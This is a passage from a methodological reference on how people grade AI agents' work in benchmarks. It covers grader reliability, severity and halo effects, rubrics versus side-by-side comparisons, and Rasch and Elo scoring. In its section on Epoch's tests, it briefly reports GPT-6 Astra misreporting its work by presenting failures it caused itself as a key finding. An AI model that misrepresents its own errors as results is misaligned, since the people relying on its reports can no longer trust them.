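*Consensual Assessment in the New Domain of E-Textiles* (Phonethibsavads, Dahn and colleagues, 2020) added a group between experts and novices. The graders judged 40 e-textiles, which are clothes and accessories with electronics sewn into them. Three graders were pioneers of the field, four were schoolteachers who had trained in it and taught it for about 100 hours, and 19 were trainee teachers with no experience of it.

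The right-hand column of the table, calculated for this reference with the Spearman-Brown formula, shows how little a single novice's grade is worth.

| Work | Graders | Panel reliability | Single-grader reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 10 poets | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Poems | 102 students (four dropped for missing grades) | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Stories | 10 writers | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Stories | 106 students | 0.93 | 0.10 |
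| E-textiles | 3 pioneers | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| E-textiles | 4 schoolteachers | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| E-textiles | 19 trainee teachers | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Pooling many novices makes up for their inconsistency but not for their different taste. One writer's grades for the stories should correlate at about 0.74 with the average grade from all such writers. The average of the 106 students would also correlate with it at about 0.74, so the whole group of students was worth roughly one writer. For the poems, the students were worth less than one poet, with a correlation of 0.24 compared with 0.58. (These figures were calculated for this reference and assume that the experts made independent errors.)

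Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the students agreed with the experts more on stories than on poems because more people read fiction than poetry. Film doesn't fit this explanation well. In a study that Kaufman and Baer describe, 129 students rated 680 films, and their ratings correlated with critics' at only 0.43, although nearly everyone watches films. Ratings from websites where anyone can vote and many users are enthusiasts correlated with the critics' at 0.72.

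Enthusiasts also graded creative writing well. Kaufman and Baer report that when high-school students with a talent for writing graded the 28 poems and 27 stories mentioned earlier, their grades correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. Correcting for the unreliability of both panels would raise these correlations to about 0.92 and 0.95, compared with 0.24 and 0.77 for the college students (calculated for this reference). The two studies used different poems and stories, but the talented students' taste seems to have been very close to the experts'.

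The e-textile teachers fit the same pattern. Panels of two pioneers and two teachers had an average reliability of 0.79, which suggests that both groups looked for similar things. The pioneers were stricter, however. Their grades averaged 2.58 on a five-point scale, while the teachers and the novices both averaged 3.27. (Phonethibsavads and colleagues call the gap between pioneers and novices statistically significant, but their own table gives p = 0.075.)

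### When less expertise is enough

Kaufman and Baer would accept novices as graders in three situations. A researcher may want to know what ordinary people think, as with a film for a general audience. Earlier research may have shown that novices' grades match experts' closely enough. Or the novices may have learned to match experts by studying examples that experts had graded. In one such study, five people with graduate training in psychology studied graded examples, then graded 20 new drawings. Their grades correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for overall creativity. No untrained group graded the drawings, so it isn't clear how much the examples helped.

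Amateurs can also match experts at narrow tasks with visible answers. When NASA let amateur astronomers locate craters in photographs of Mars, the average of the positions they marked agreed with scientists' findings.

Kaufman and Baer think that a correlation of 0.71 between novices' and experts' grades might be good enough for comparing two large groups of stories, because random errors average out. That argument is risky for AI agents, which can differ in the qualities on which novices and experts disagree. Phonethibsavads and colleagues describe a study of improvised theatre in which novices gave much higher grades to scenes with gimmicks, such as audience members supplying lines of dialogue, while experts looked at the performers' technique. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1's work stood out for its appearance and GPT-5's for its accuracy. If appearance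 impresses novices more than it impresses professionals, a panel of novices would favour Claude however many tasks they graded.

### Good practitioners and good graders

People who are good at the work don't necessarily grade it reliably. In Maud Hickey's *An Application of Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, five groups graded 11 pieces of music by fourth- and fifth-graders. Reliability was 0.73 for music theorists, 0.64 for music teachers, 0.61 for seventh-graders, 0.50 for second-graders and 0.04 for composers. The composers' grades also correlated weakly or negatively with the other groups' grades.

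Phonethibsavads and colleagues explain that teachers are used to assessing beginners, whereas the composers graded by their own stylistic preferences. This is plausible, but there were only three composers. If the 0.04 is a Cronbach's alpha, its 95% confidence interval (calculated for this reference) reaches about 0.7, almost as high as the theorists' figure. The two groups of children agreed with each other but not with the teachers or theorists, so consistency alone doesn't make someone a qualified grader.

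Agent benchmarks select graders mainly for their skill at the work. Patwardhan and colleagues required the experts on GDPval to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and the average was 14. Candidates also needed a record of promotion and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The consulting benchmark described earlier used former consultants from leading firms. The Remote Labor Index is unusual because it tested people on grading itself, by checking how well they agreed on sample projects.

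There seems to be no published test of whether years of practice, interviews or quizzes predict how well someone grades. The limited indirect evidence doesn't favour the most specialised experts, since at the Norwegian research funders, specialists in an application's subject disagreed more than other panel members did. OpenAI could run such a test on its existing GDPval grades. Three experts graded each deliverable, so it could check whether those with more experience agreed more often with the other two.

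Many researchers say little about their graders. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu et al., 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long computer-generated texts. Of the papers that described their graders, half used people the researchers called experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors. Only 22% of all the papers mention any procedure for ensuring grading quality. Among papers with more than one grader, only 51% report how well the graders agreed.

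### Severity and halo

Medical examiners call strict colleagues "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a 1974 review of the clinical exam for membership of Britain's Royal College of Physicians. Among candidates examined by one known hawk, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the others.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured examiners' severity in a later version of the exam, using 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners. Differences in severity accounted for 12% of the variation in marks. In another exam, on communication skills, they accounted for 44%, while differences between students accounted for 10.3%. If all the remaining variation was error, one examiner's reliability in that exam was about 0.10, and removing every difference in severity would have raised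 it only to 0.18 (calculated for this reference).

A severe grader affects a candidate's result less when many people grade the same candidate. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* notes that severity had little effect on the outcome of the physicians' exam, partly because ten examiners saw each candidate. Agent benchmarks rarely have more than three graders per deliverable. However, severity cancels out of a comparison between two agents if the same people grade both.

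A halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression influences the grades for separate qualities. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner whose first impression of a student affects every later mark. A halo effect may also explain the correlated grades in the consulting benchmark, though work that is good in one way may also tend to be good in others.

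To separate the two explanations, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, accounted for each essay's quality and each grader's severity, then checked whether a grader who was too generous on one criterion was also too generous on the others. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that AI graders showed more halo than trained people. Having the AI grade each criterion in a separate request halved the halo effect. People could similarly grade every deliverable on one criterion before starting on the next, but this would be slow for long reports because graders would have to return to each one several times.

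### Order, fatigue and drift

Graders who tire or become stricter during the day distort a comparison if they grade one agent's work earlier than another's. If a grader is half a point stricter in the afternoon, and grades all of one agent's reports in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon, the first agent gains half a point. If the order is random, the drift lowers both agents' grades equally on average and only adds noise.

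The size of these effects on expert grades of agents' work is unknown. The effects could differ a lot between benchmarks, since a GDPval comparison takes over an hour, while graders for the Remote Labor Index judge about five projects in that time. The simplest way to measure them would be to record when each grade was given and check whether grades change over a session.

### Polish and length

GDPval provides some evidence of how much appearance matters. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. They then told it to check its work for mistakes, inspect its layouts as images and avoid wordiness. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points.

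We can't attribute all of those five points to better formatting, because the instructions also told GPT-5 to check for errors of substance. The gain also doesn't prove that graders were biased, since a client would object to black squares too. To measure a bias towards polish, researchers would need to give graders the same content in a plain version and an attractive one, and see whether the grades for accuracy change. They could test for a bias towards length in the same way, by padding one version without adding information.

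### Graders who use AI

Graders may consult an AI system, with or without permission. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how seeing an AI's answer first affects the answers people give. They paid 410 online workers to label quotes from community discussions by theme, such as distrust of vaccines, with five workers per quote.

Without help, a majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given the same quotes. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels appeared on screen. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' majority choices. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the choices of workers who had no help and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its labels, although the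 labels themselves hadn't changed.

The workers with AI help were no faster, but they were more confident. They weren't experts, and experts may be harder to sway. But if experts respond the same way, graders who consult the same AI will agree more with one another without knowing any more about the work. They may also pick up the AI's faults, including any bias toward work by related models.

AI can also help people notice more in a text. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, asked 400 people to interpret three poems. Explanations from people who saw one AI interpretation scored 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale than explanations from those who saw none. Some of the improvement may have come from borrowing the AI's ideas, since people whose answers overlapped most with the AI's text also scored closest to the AI. Graders could get the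 benefit and stay independent by recording one grade before they see the AI's comments and another afterward.

### Work that graders believe is AI-made

The labelling experiment includes a small test of whether people judge work differently when they know it came from AI. Schroeder and colleagues told some workers that the suggested labels came from AI and told others only that they were suggestions. Both groups found the labels about equally helpful. This is weak evidence that the source doesn't matter, because a label is much simpler than a legal memo, and workers in the second group may have guessed that the suggestions came from AI.

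A bias could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark, because the word "AI" might shift a whole panel's grades without making the graders agree less, as the artists' ages did in Hennessey's collage study.

Graders for the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the freelancer's. GDPval's graders aren't told the source of each deliverable, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that style can reveal it, for example because Claude often writes in the first person. Rewriting every deliverable in a uniform style would hide the source better, but it would change the work the experts are supposed to grade.

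Benchmark designers could ask graders, after they give their verdict, to guess whether a professional or an AI did the work. Correct guesses wouldn't prove bias, since a grader may conclude that an AI wrote a report because the report is bad. A stronger test would be to tell some graders that an AI produced a professional's work and see whether that work loses more often with them.

### Training and hidden checks

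Graders often practise on shared examples before they start. In the poem study by Zhi and colleagues, two graders with English degrees discussed the scoring rules in two-hour training sessions, then independently graded the answers of 70 participants. For the quality of the interpretation and the writing, the ICC for a single grader was 0.76, more than twice the figure for the poets who graded poems without training.

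That doesn't show that the training doubled their reliability, because no untrained pair graded the same answers. The two graders also had a detailed rubric, and they were grading explanations of poems rather than poems. The 70 participants came equally from the groups with and without AI help, which widened the spread of quality and so raised the ICC.

Training doesn't always produce close agreement, even on simple questions. Mei and colleagues trained their paper reviewers for three weeks. Most of the questions asked only whether a paper reported a certain detail. After training, the reviewers matched the lead researchers' answers to the yes/no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

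Hidden checks can catch careless graders while the work is under way. Schroeder and colleagues mixed two questions with well-established answers into each worker's 20 quotes, and workers failed 11.6% of these checks. The failure rate was about the same with and without AI suggestions, even though the suggestions greatly changed their other answers. Easy questions like these can't catch workers who copy the AI if the AI also gets the questions right. A better check for copying would include cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

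Graders can also receive the same deliverable twice without warning, to test their consistency. In a related check on AI essay graders, Sunkavalli had old and new versions of a model grade the same 20 essays, which detected four of the five changes in severity that the full study had found. People are harder to check this way because they may remember a long report, so the second reading should come weeks later.

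Evaluators should be careful about which graders they replace. A consistently strict grader is still useful because a statistical model can correct for severity, unlike a grader who gives the same report a 3 and then an 8. A grader who often disagrees with the rest may be the only one who opens the 3D model or checks the formulas. Removing everyone who disagrees will raise the measured agreement even if the remaining graders are no better.

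### Correcting for a severe grader

The usual tool for correcting severity is the many-facet Rasch model. It places the quality of deliverables, the severity of graders and the difficulty of criteria on one scale. In the form that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to summaries graded by people and by AI, the equation is

log (P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality − severity − difficulty − step

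P(c) is the probability that the grader gives the deliverable a grade of c on a criterion. Difficulty is how hard it is to get high grades on that criterion, and the step is how hard it is to move from grade c to the next higher grade. A better deliverable is more likely to get the higher grade, and a more severe grader is less likely to give it.

With pass/fail grades and a single criterion, the left side is the log of the odds of a pass, and it depends only on quality and severity. Suppose Anna and Ben grade the same 100 deliverables. Anna passes 30 that Ben fails, and Ben passes 10 that Anna fails. The estimated difference in severity is log(30/10), or 1.1, so Anna's odds of passing any given deliverable are three times Ben's.

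Now suppose that Ben alone grades one agent's work and passes 40% of it, while Anna alone grades another agent's work and passes 55%. The second agent looks better. But Ben's odds of a pass are 40 to 60, and three times those odds is 120 to 60, or a pass rate of 67%. If Anna had graded both agents, the first would probably have won. (The example was made up for this reference and assumes that each agent's deliverables are similar in quality.)

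The correction depends on the 100 deliverables that both people graded. Without shared deliverables linking Anna and Ben, either directly or through other graders, the model couldn't separate Ben's strictness from his agent's weakness. The correction also assumes that each grader's severity stays the same, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that severity can drift and needs monitoring.

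*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses this kind of model to correct people's grades of AI output. Sunkavalli uses a simpler correction, adjusting AI graders' scores based on a sample of essays with known human grades. In the worst case, this cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. It didn't remove disagreements about particular essays, and no correction for severity can. Such a correction would therefore do little for Norwegian grant reviews, where severity makes up only about 3% of the error.

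Judge response theory, which creativity researchers developed from the statistics of school tests, treats each grader like a test question. Some of its models estimate how well each grader distinguishes good work from bad, as well as how severe they are. These models give less weight to a grader who scores nearly everything a 6 or 7, with little relation to quality. Rasch models treat all graders as equally good at telling good work from bad, but they come with checks for graders whose scores don't fit the model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used such checks on ratings of hate speech and found that nine AI models differed from people in how they used the rating scale as well as in severity.

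### How training can narrow what graders see

Training can make graders agree by teaching them to ignore what they would otherwise disagree about. The three readers of the heat-pump report gave it 8, 6 and 5 because they valued different things. A trainer could bring these grades closer by telling everyone to check whether the figures match their sources and whether the recommendation is clear. The former sales director might then stop deducting points for the lack of installers' prices, even though that criticism could be the most useful one the manufacturer receives.

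Kaufman and Baer object to training experts for much the same reason. They are more favourable to training novices with examples that untrained experts have graded, because the standard still comes from the experts.

The same approach can test whether training has gone too far. An untrained panel from the same profession can grade a sample of the deliverables that the trained panel graded. If each panel's average is reliable but the two averages correlate weakly, as the students' and poets' did, the training has changed what the grades measure.

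## Which is most consistent: an overall verdict, a rubric or a side-by-side comparison?

Graders agree most closely on yes/no rubric items about visible facts, but such items leave the hardest judgements to whoever wrote the rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a weight for each, and like training, it directs graders' attention to particular qualities. An evaluator can instead ask graders for an overall verdict on the deliverable, or for a side-by-side comparison, in which they choose the better of two deliverables for the same task.

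### One report in three formats

Suppose the strategy consultant, the market analyst and the former sales director grade the heat-pump report again, once in each format.

To reach an overall verdict, each expert decides whether the manufacturer could act on the report. The consultant and the analyst think it could. The sales director disagrees, because the report leaves out what installers charge, and without that nobody can tell whether a sales office would pay for itself. The report passes by two votes to one.

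For the rubric, they mark five items as met or not met. All three agree about every item, but the consultant and the sales director would weight the items differently:

| Item | Met? | Consultant's weight | Sales director's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the size of the market | Yes | 25 | 20 |
| Explains the subsidies | Yes | 20 | 15 |
| Describes the main competitors | Yes | 20 | 15 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | Yes | 25 | 10 |
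| Gives installers' prices | No | 10 | 40 |
| **Score** | | **90** | **60** |

The graders agree perfectly, but the score is 90 or 60 depending on who chose the weights. The first item counts as met even though the estimate uses sales figures from before the subsidies changed, because the item doesn't require recent figures.

For the comparison, the three read the agent's report beside one by a freelance analyst. They all prefer the agent's report if the freelancer only summarised a trade association's brochure, but they all prefer the freelancer's to that same report if the freelancer phoned twenty installers to ask about prices.

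### Comparing agreement across formats

Raw agreement can't show which format is most consistent, because the agreement rate depends on how many answers graders can choose from. Two graders who guess, choosing each answer equally often, will agree half the time on pass or fail but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. On a 100-point scale, even careful graders rarely give the same mark.

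*Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes early evidence on such marks. In 1912, 142 teachers marked the same two English papers out of 100, and their marks ran from 60 to 97 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other. A century later, marks from teachers with special training in assessing writing still ranged from 50 to 93. These ranges make the disagreement look worse than it was, because each depends only on the highest and lowest marks. But in a 1930 study, 61 teachers marked the same work twice, 11 weeks apart, and for most assignments only about a quarter of them gave the same mark again.

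The Remote Labor Index used both pass/fail verdicts and comparisons between agents on the same projects. Estimated kappa was 0.14 to 0.36 for the verdicts and 0.35 to 0.45 for the comparisons. This slightly favours comparisons, although passes were so rare that a low kappa for the verdicts was likely anyway. The two health, law and finance benchmarks that use yes/no criteria had kappas of 0.37 and 0.59, so criteria don't guarantee close agreement either. A proper test would randomly assign experts to the three formats and have them all grade the same agents' work, but there seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

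### Evidence on rubrics

Most research on rubrics comes from schools and universities, and its results are mixed. Jönsson and Balan report that a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby found most rubric-based assessments below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. A more favourable 2014 review by Brookhart and Chen concluded that rubrics can produce reliable grades if the criteria and level descriptions are clear and focused and the graders have enough training. *A review of rubric use in higher education* also finds that rubrics can give graders a fairly similar understanding of students' work, but it calls for more rigorous research.

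It is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the rubric itself, because people who write clear rubrics usually train their graders too, and the training may account for much of the agreement.

*Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) reports a small experiment on a related question, whether graders agree more if they judge work in parts. Sweden uses grades to select pupils for upper-secondary school, but the paper notes that teachers there agree poorly and that earlier attempts to improve this had failed. In the experiment, 24 teachers graded English writing by four 12-year-olds, each of whom had completed four assignments. Thirteen teachers, chosen at random, graded each assignment as it arrived during the semester and then gave each pupil a final grade. The other eleven received all 16 pieces at once and gave only final grades.

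Pairs of teachers who had graded each assignment gave the same final grade 66% of the time (kappa 0.60), compared with 46% (kappa 0.41) for pairs who had not. Within each group, teachers ranked the four pupils in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94, so grading each assignment mainly helped them agree on how high a grade each pupil deserved.

The experiment covered only four pupils, so the result may not hold for other work. It also divided the work by assignment and not by individual qualities of the writing, so every teacher still had to decide how to weigh a lively style against poor grammar. A rubric takes that decision away from the grader.

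### Why yes/no items raise agreement

To give an overall verdict, a grader has to notice the faults, decide how serious each one is, weigh them against the merits and settle on a standard for acceptable work. Two graders can differ at any of these steps. If a rubric asks for installers' prices, a grader only has to check whether the report gives them, because whoever wrote the rubric has already decided that prices matter and how much.

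This works less well if the items require interpretation. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024), an interview study of ten examiners of undergraduate theses, notes that researchers widely accept that common criteria don't make thesis grades consistent. The grades still depend on how each examiner understands the rubric and what they think a good thesis is.

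Graders who agree closely on single items can also disagree once those items are combined into an overall result. Suppose a deliverable meets all 20 items of a rubric, and two graders agree on 95% of their marks because each occasionally overlooks something. If the score is the share of items met, the graders' scores will differ by only about three points out of 100 on average. But if passing requires meeting every item, each grader will pass this deliverable only 59% of the time, and they will agree on whether it passes just 52% of the time. (These figures are calculations made for this reference and assume that mistakes are independent and equally likely for every item.) Benchmark developers who publish agreement on single items but rank agents by the share of tasks with every item met should therefore also publish agreement on whole tasks.

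### Who writes the rubric

Rubrics that use levels instead of yes/no items usually combine them with a weighted sum. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, use this version in a tool for revising text:

overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / L

Each s is the text's level on one criterion, L is the highest level, and the weights w add up to 100. In their example, a text reaches level 3 of 5 on clarity, engagement and fit with the brand, which have a combined weight of 80, and level 2 on creativity, which has a weight of 20. The score is (80 × 3 + 20 × 2)/5, or 56.

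Someone who gave creativity 60% of the weight would still score the text at 48, because it is similarly mediocre on every criterion. Weights matter much more for uneven work such as the heat-pump report, where changing the weights moved the score by 30 points. AI agents often produce uneven work. GPT-5.5, for example, made an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the underlying 3D model was malformed.

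Bai and colleagues cite research showing that people also add, split and revise their criteria as they see more of an AI's output. An architect who writes a rubric before seeing any agent's work may not think to require that the picture and the model show the same bathroom, because a human colleague would rarely deliver two that didn't match.

The most direct way to measure how much a rubric's author affects scores would be to have two experts independently write rubrics for the same task and two graders apply both to the same deliverables. If the graders' scores correlated at 0.9 under either rubric, but scores from the two rubrics correlated at only 0.6, agreement between graders would greatly overstate the scores' reliability. No such study of agents' work seems to exist. The closest evidence is the study of business cases described earlier, in which scores from an AI grader with its own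 rubric had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human scores.

### Meeting the items and failing the task

Mazeika and colleagues decided against detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design and other work whose quality is hard to specify. They later found faults such as browser games that worked but had amateurish graphics, and voice-overs that sounded robotic. Poor quality was the most common kind of fault, affecting 45.6% of deliverables.

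A jewellery project in the index shows how this can happen. A client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one, along with realistic images in rose and yellow gold. A rubric could check the shape of the stone, the file and the two colours. The Center for AI Safety describes Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier AIs' rings, but still unprofessional on close inspection because the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded. A jeweller could add an item about prongs, but the next agent might make a mistake that nobody had thought to list.

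Epoch AI, a research institute, has tested AI systems on its own employees' work in both formats. In early 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks and gave each result an overall verdict. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a task counted as completed only if Ho would want to use the result in practice. AI failed all of the tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

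*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the test to five categories of work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the work with rubrics. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric items, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. On a rubric, an agent can get credit for running an experiment and writing up the results even when a mistake like this makes the conclusion worthless.

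The contrast between 65% and no acceptable tasks comes partly from the design of the test. Epoch defined a score of 100% as the point at which AI could take over a task, so an average of 65% would look like failure. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has already partly automated its chart-making. That left tasks that AI couldn't yet do. Newer models haven't changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

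Rubric scores can also mislead readers about how quickly agents are improving. If a task has ten items and an agent independently meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all ten on about 1% of tasks. At 80% per item the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60% (calculated for this reference). An agent's rubric score could therefore rise for a long time with little effect on how many tasks it completes, and then a small further gain could increase that number substantially.

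### Turning comparisons into scores

Side-by-side comparisons let graders use standards that nobody has written down. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* argues that people prefer judging one piece of writing against another to placing a single piece in a category. The company has run such assessments for ten years, so it has an interest in the answer, but the method also has a well-developed theory.

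The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the idea in 1927. Each time a person looks at a piece of work, the quality they perceive varies a little around an average, and in a comparison they choose whichever piece seems better at that moment. If two works are far apart in quality, nearly everyone will choose the same one. If they are close, the choices will be nearly even. The share of people who prefer A therefore shows how far apart the works are. In the simplest version, with perceptions that follow a bell curve,

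P(A preferred to B) = Φ((quality of A − quality of B) / (σ√2))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the perceptions, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If A is better than B by one σ, people will prefer A 76% of the time.

Most evaluators now use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which gives very similar results with easier arithmetic. Every work has a positive strength, and

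P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Suppose graders compare two reports 20 times and prefer A 15 times. The odds are 15 to 5, so A's strength is three times B's, and the model predicts that A will win 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of further comparisons. If B is in turn twice as strong as a third report, C, then A is six times as strong as C and should beat it 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

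The Bradley-Terry model is closely related to the Rasch model that corrects for severe graders. Under the Rasch model with pass/fail grades, strictness lowers a grader's odds of passing A and of passing B by the same factor. If the grader passes only one of them, that factor cancels out, and the odds that it is A are a to b, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons therefore remove differences in severity, so there is no need to estimate them.

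The benefit of side-by-side comparison depends on how much of the disagreement comes from some graders being harsher than others. It would have been large for the physics instructors who graded middling exam scripts, but small for the reviewers of Norwegian grant applications, where differences in severity made up only about 3% of the error. The sales director and the consultant would still choose different reports, because the director values installers' prices and the consultant values a clearer argument.

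The model also assumes that a single scale of quality can explain all the results. Suppose most graders prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its layout, and C to A for its recommendation. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, and if the three margins were the same, the model would give A, B and C equal strengths. An evaluator should check for such cycles before publishing a ranking.

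### How many comparisons it takes

AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, from an English exam board, explains that many examiners judge each student's work many times, so one rogue judgement can't decide the result. Researchers usually report the reliability of the resulting scores as scale separation reliability:

SSR = (variance of the estimated scores − average error variance) / variance of the estimated scores

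This is the same reliability ratio as before, but it uses scores estimated from comparisons instead of grades. A 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments by San Verhavert and colleagues found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

These figures describe the combined result of many judgements, so comparing them with one grader's reliability would be unfair. Suppose an evaluator wants to rank 30 reports on the same topic. With 12 comparisons per report, graders would make 180 comparisons of two reports each, which takes 360 readings if they read both reports every time. If a single grade has a reliability of 0.33, as for the college students' poems, a panel of five would also reach about 0.70, with only 150 readings (calculated for this reference). Comparisons could still take less time if graders can make each one quickly, as with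 short essays. They are less likely to save time on work like GDPval's, where each comparison took over an hour.

The school assessments also benefited from having many students do the same task, so graders could compare any two of their essays. Graders can't sensibly compare deliverables from different projects, such as a heat-pump report and an engagement ring. Agent benchmarks therefore usually calculate a strength for each agent instead of each deliverable. Each project contributes a few comparisons between agents, and the scores describe the agents' average performance across projects.

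### Adaptive pairing

An evaluator can try to make fewer comparisons by pairing works that have done about equally well so far. The evaluator would learn little from comparing a report that has won nearly every comparison with one that has lost nearly every one. But Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment found in simulations that this adaptive pairing inflates the reliability statistic, which can be fairly high even if the simulated judges choose at random.

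Suppose graders choose by coin toss and one report happens to win its first four comparisons. With random pairing, its next eight opponents are average reports, and it will win about four times. Its record is then eight wins out of 12, so the model rates it twice as strong as an average report. The later results have reduced the effect of its early luck.

With adaptive pairing, the next eight opponents are other reports that won early by luck. The report again wins about four, but the model counts these as wins against strong opponents. If it rates those opponents four times as strong as an average report, it will rate this one about 5.5 times as strong as average (calculated for this reference). The reverse happens to reports that lost early. The scores end up far apart, and the formula for SSR counts the wide spread as real differences in quality.

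A safer check is to divide the graders into two random groups, have each group make its own comparisons, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the graders are guessing, the two rankings will be unrelated, even if each group's scores are widely spread. The groups must choose their pairs separately, because otherwise chance results in one group could affect which pairs the other compares.

### Better is not the same as acceptable

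Side-by-side comparisons can show whether one agent is better than another even when both almost always fail. The original Remote Labor Index study tested GPT-5 in two set-ups. GPT-5 passed only four projects (1.7%) when it typed commands and two (0.8%) when it operated a graphical desktop. The comparisons also drew on the many other projects and showed hardly any difference between the set-ups.

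Mazeika and colleagues report the results of the comparisons as Elo scores, which come from chess. They are Bradley-Terry strengths on a logarithmic scale:

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's score − B's score) / 400)

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-5 scored about 437 with commands and 432 with the desktop, so the command set-up should win just 50.7% of comparisons between the two. Manus, the best agent, scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest, scored 411, so Manus should beat it 64% of the time.

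None of these scores shows whether a client would accept the work. The Elo scores that Mazeika and colleagues report don't match their automation rates well, although they fixed the human freelancers' score at 1,000 to try to connect the two and describe them as fully compatible. Manus scored 491 points below the freelancers, so it should equal or beat them on about 5.6% of projects, but it did so on only 2.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures are 3.3% and 0.8% (calculated for this reference). All six agents did worse than their Elo scores predict, so the gap is probably not just chance. An Elo score is therefore a poor substitute for asking graders directly whether the work is acceptable.

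The same limitation applies to comparisons with a professional's work, because the win rate depends on how good that work is. In the Bradley-Terry model, if an agent wins half its comparisons with a typical professional, its win rate would fall to a third against work twice as strong and rise to two-thirds against work half as strong. If the professional's work wouldn't satisfy a client, an agent can win without producing anything usable.

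An overall verdict answers the client's question most directly, but it depends heavily on where each grader sets the standard. It also hides improvement below that standard, such as an agent's progress from empty files to nearly finished designs. Unlike a bare verdict or preference, a rubric can show that improvement and show developers what to fix. Rubrics are most convincing for claims about specific content, such as how often an agent's legal memos cite the correct statute.

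### Combining formats

The Remote Labor Index's comparisons already combine a judgement about acceptability with a preference. If at least one agent has failed the project, graders choose the deliverable that is closer to acceptable, so an agent can't win with a beautiful picture of a bathroom if its rival comes closer to delivering the floor plan that the client ordered. If both have succeeded, graders choose the deliverable of higher quality. If the three graders each give a different answer, the result is a draw. Once agents often produce acceptable work, these comparisons can still separate the best from the merely adequate, which pass/fail verdicts alone could not do.

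Another option is to include works that mark the standard. AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* explains that examiners can turn a ranking into grades by adding scripts that represent the boundaries between grades. For the heat-pump task, an evaluator could ask several manufacturers to choose reports that are only just good enough to act on, then mix these with the agents' reports. Any agent's report that ranks above them would count as acceptable. Experts still have to make an overall judgement about the boundary reports, but there are few enough for many experts to study each one carefully.

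Graders can also score each new work against a fixed set of examples, which avoids comparing every work with many others. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* tested this method on texts by upper-elementary students. The scores agreed with those from overall grades and from rubrics, but depended less on who did the grading and which task the student was given. Agent benchmarks would probably need separate examples for each kind of work, and better ones as agents improve.

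An evaluator can check a rubric and an overall verdict against each other. Graders would first record whether a client could use the deliverable and why, then mark the rubric's items, so that the items don't influence the verdict. A report that scores 90 on the rubric but gets rejected probably has a fault that the rubric omits or underweights. If the evaluator then adds an item for installers' prices, graders need to apply it to every agent's report, including those already graded, so that agents graded later don't face a stricter test.

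## How many graders and how many tasks are needed?

The answer depends on whether an evaluator wants to judge one deliverable or an agent. The manufacturer can get a more dependable grade for its heat-pump report by having more people grade it. A company choosing between agents wants to know how well each would do on future work, and extra tasks usually help more with that than extra graders.

### Judging one deliverable

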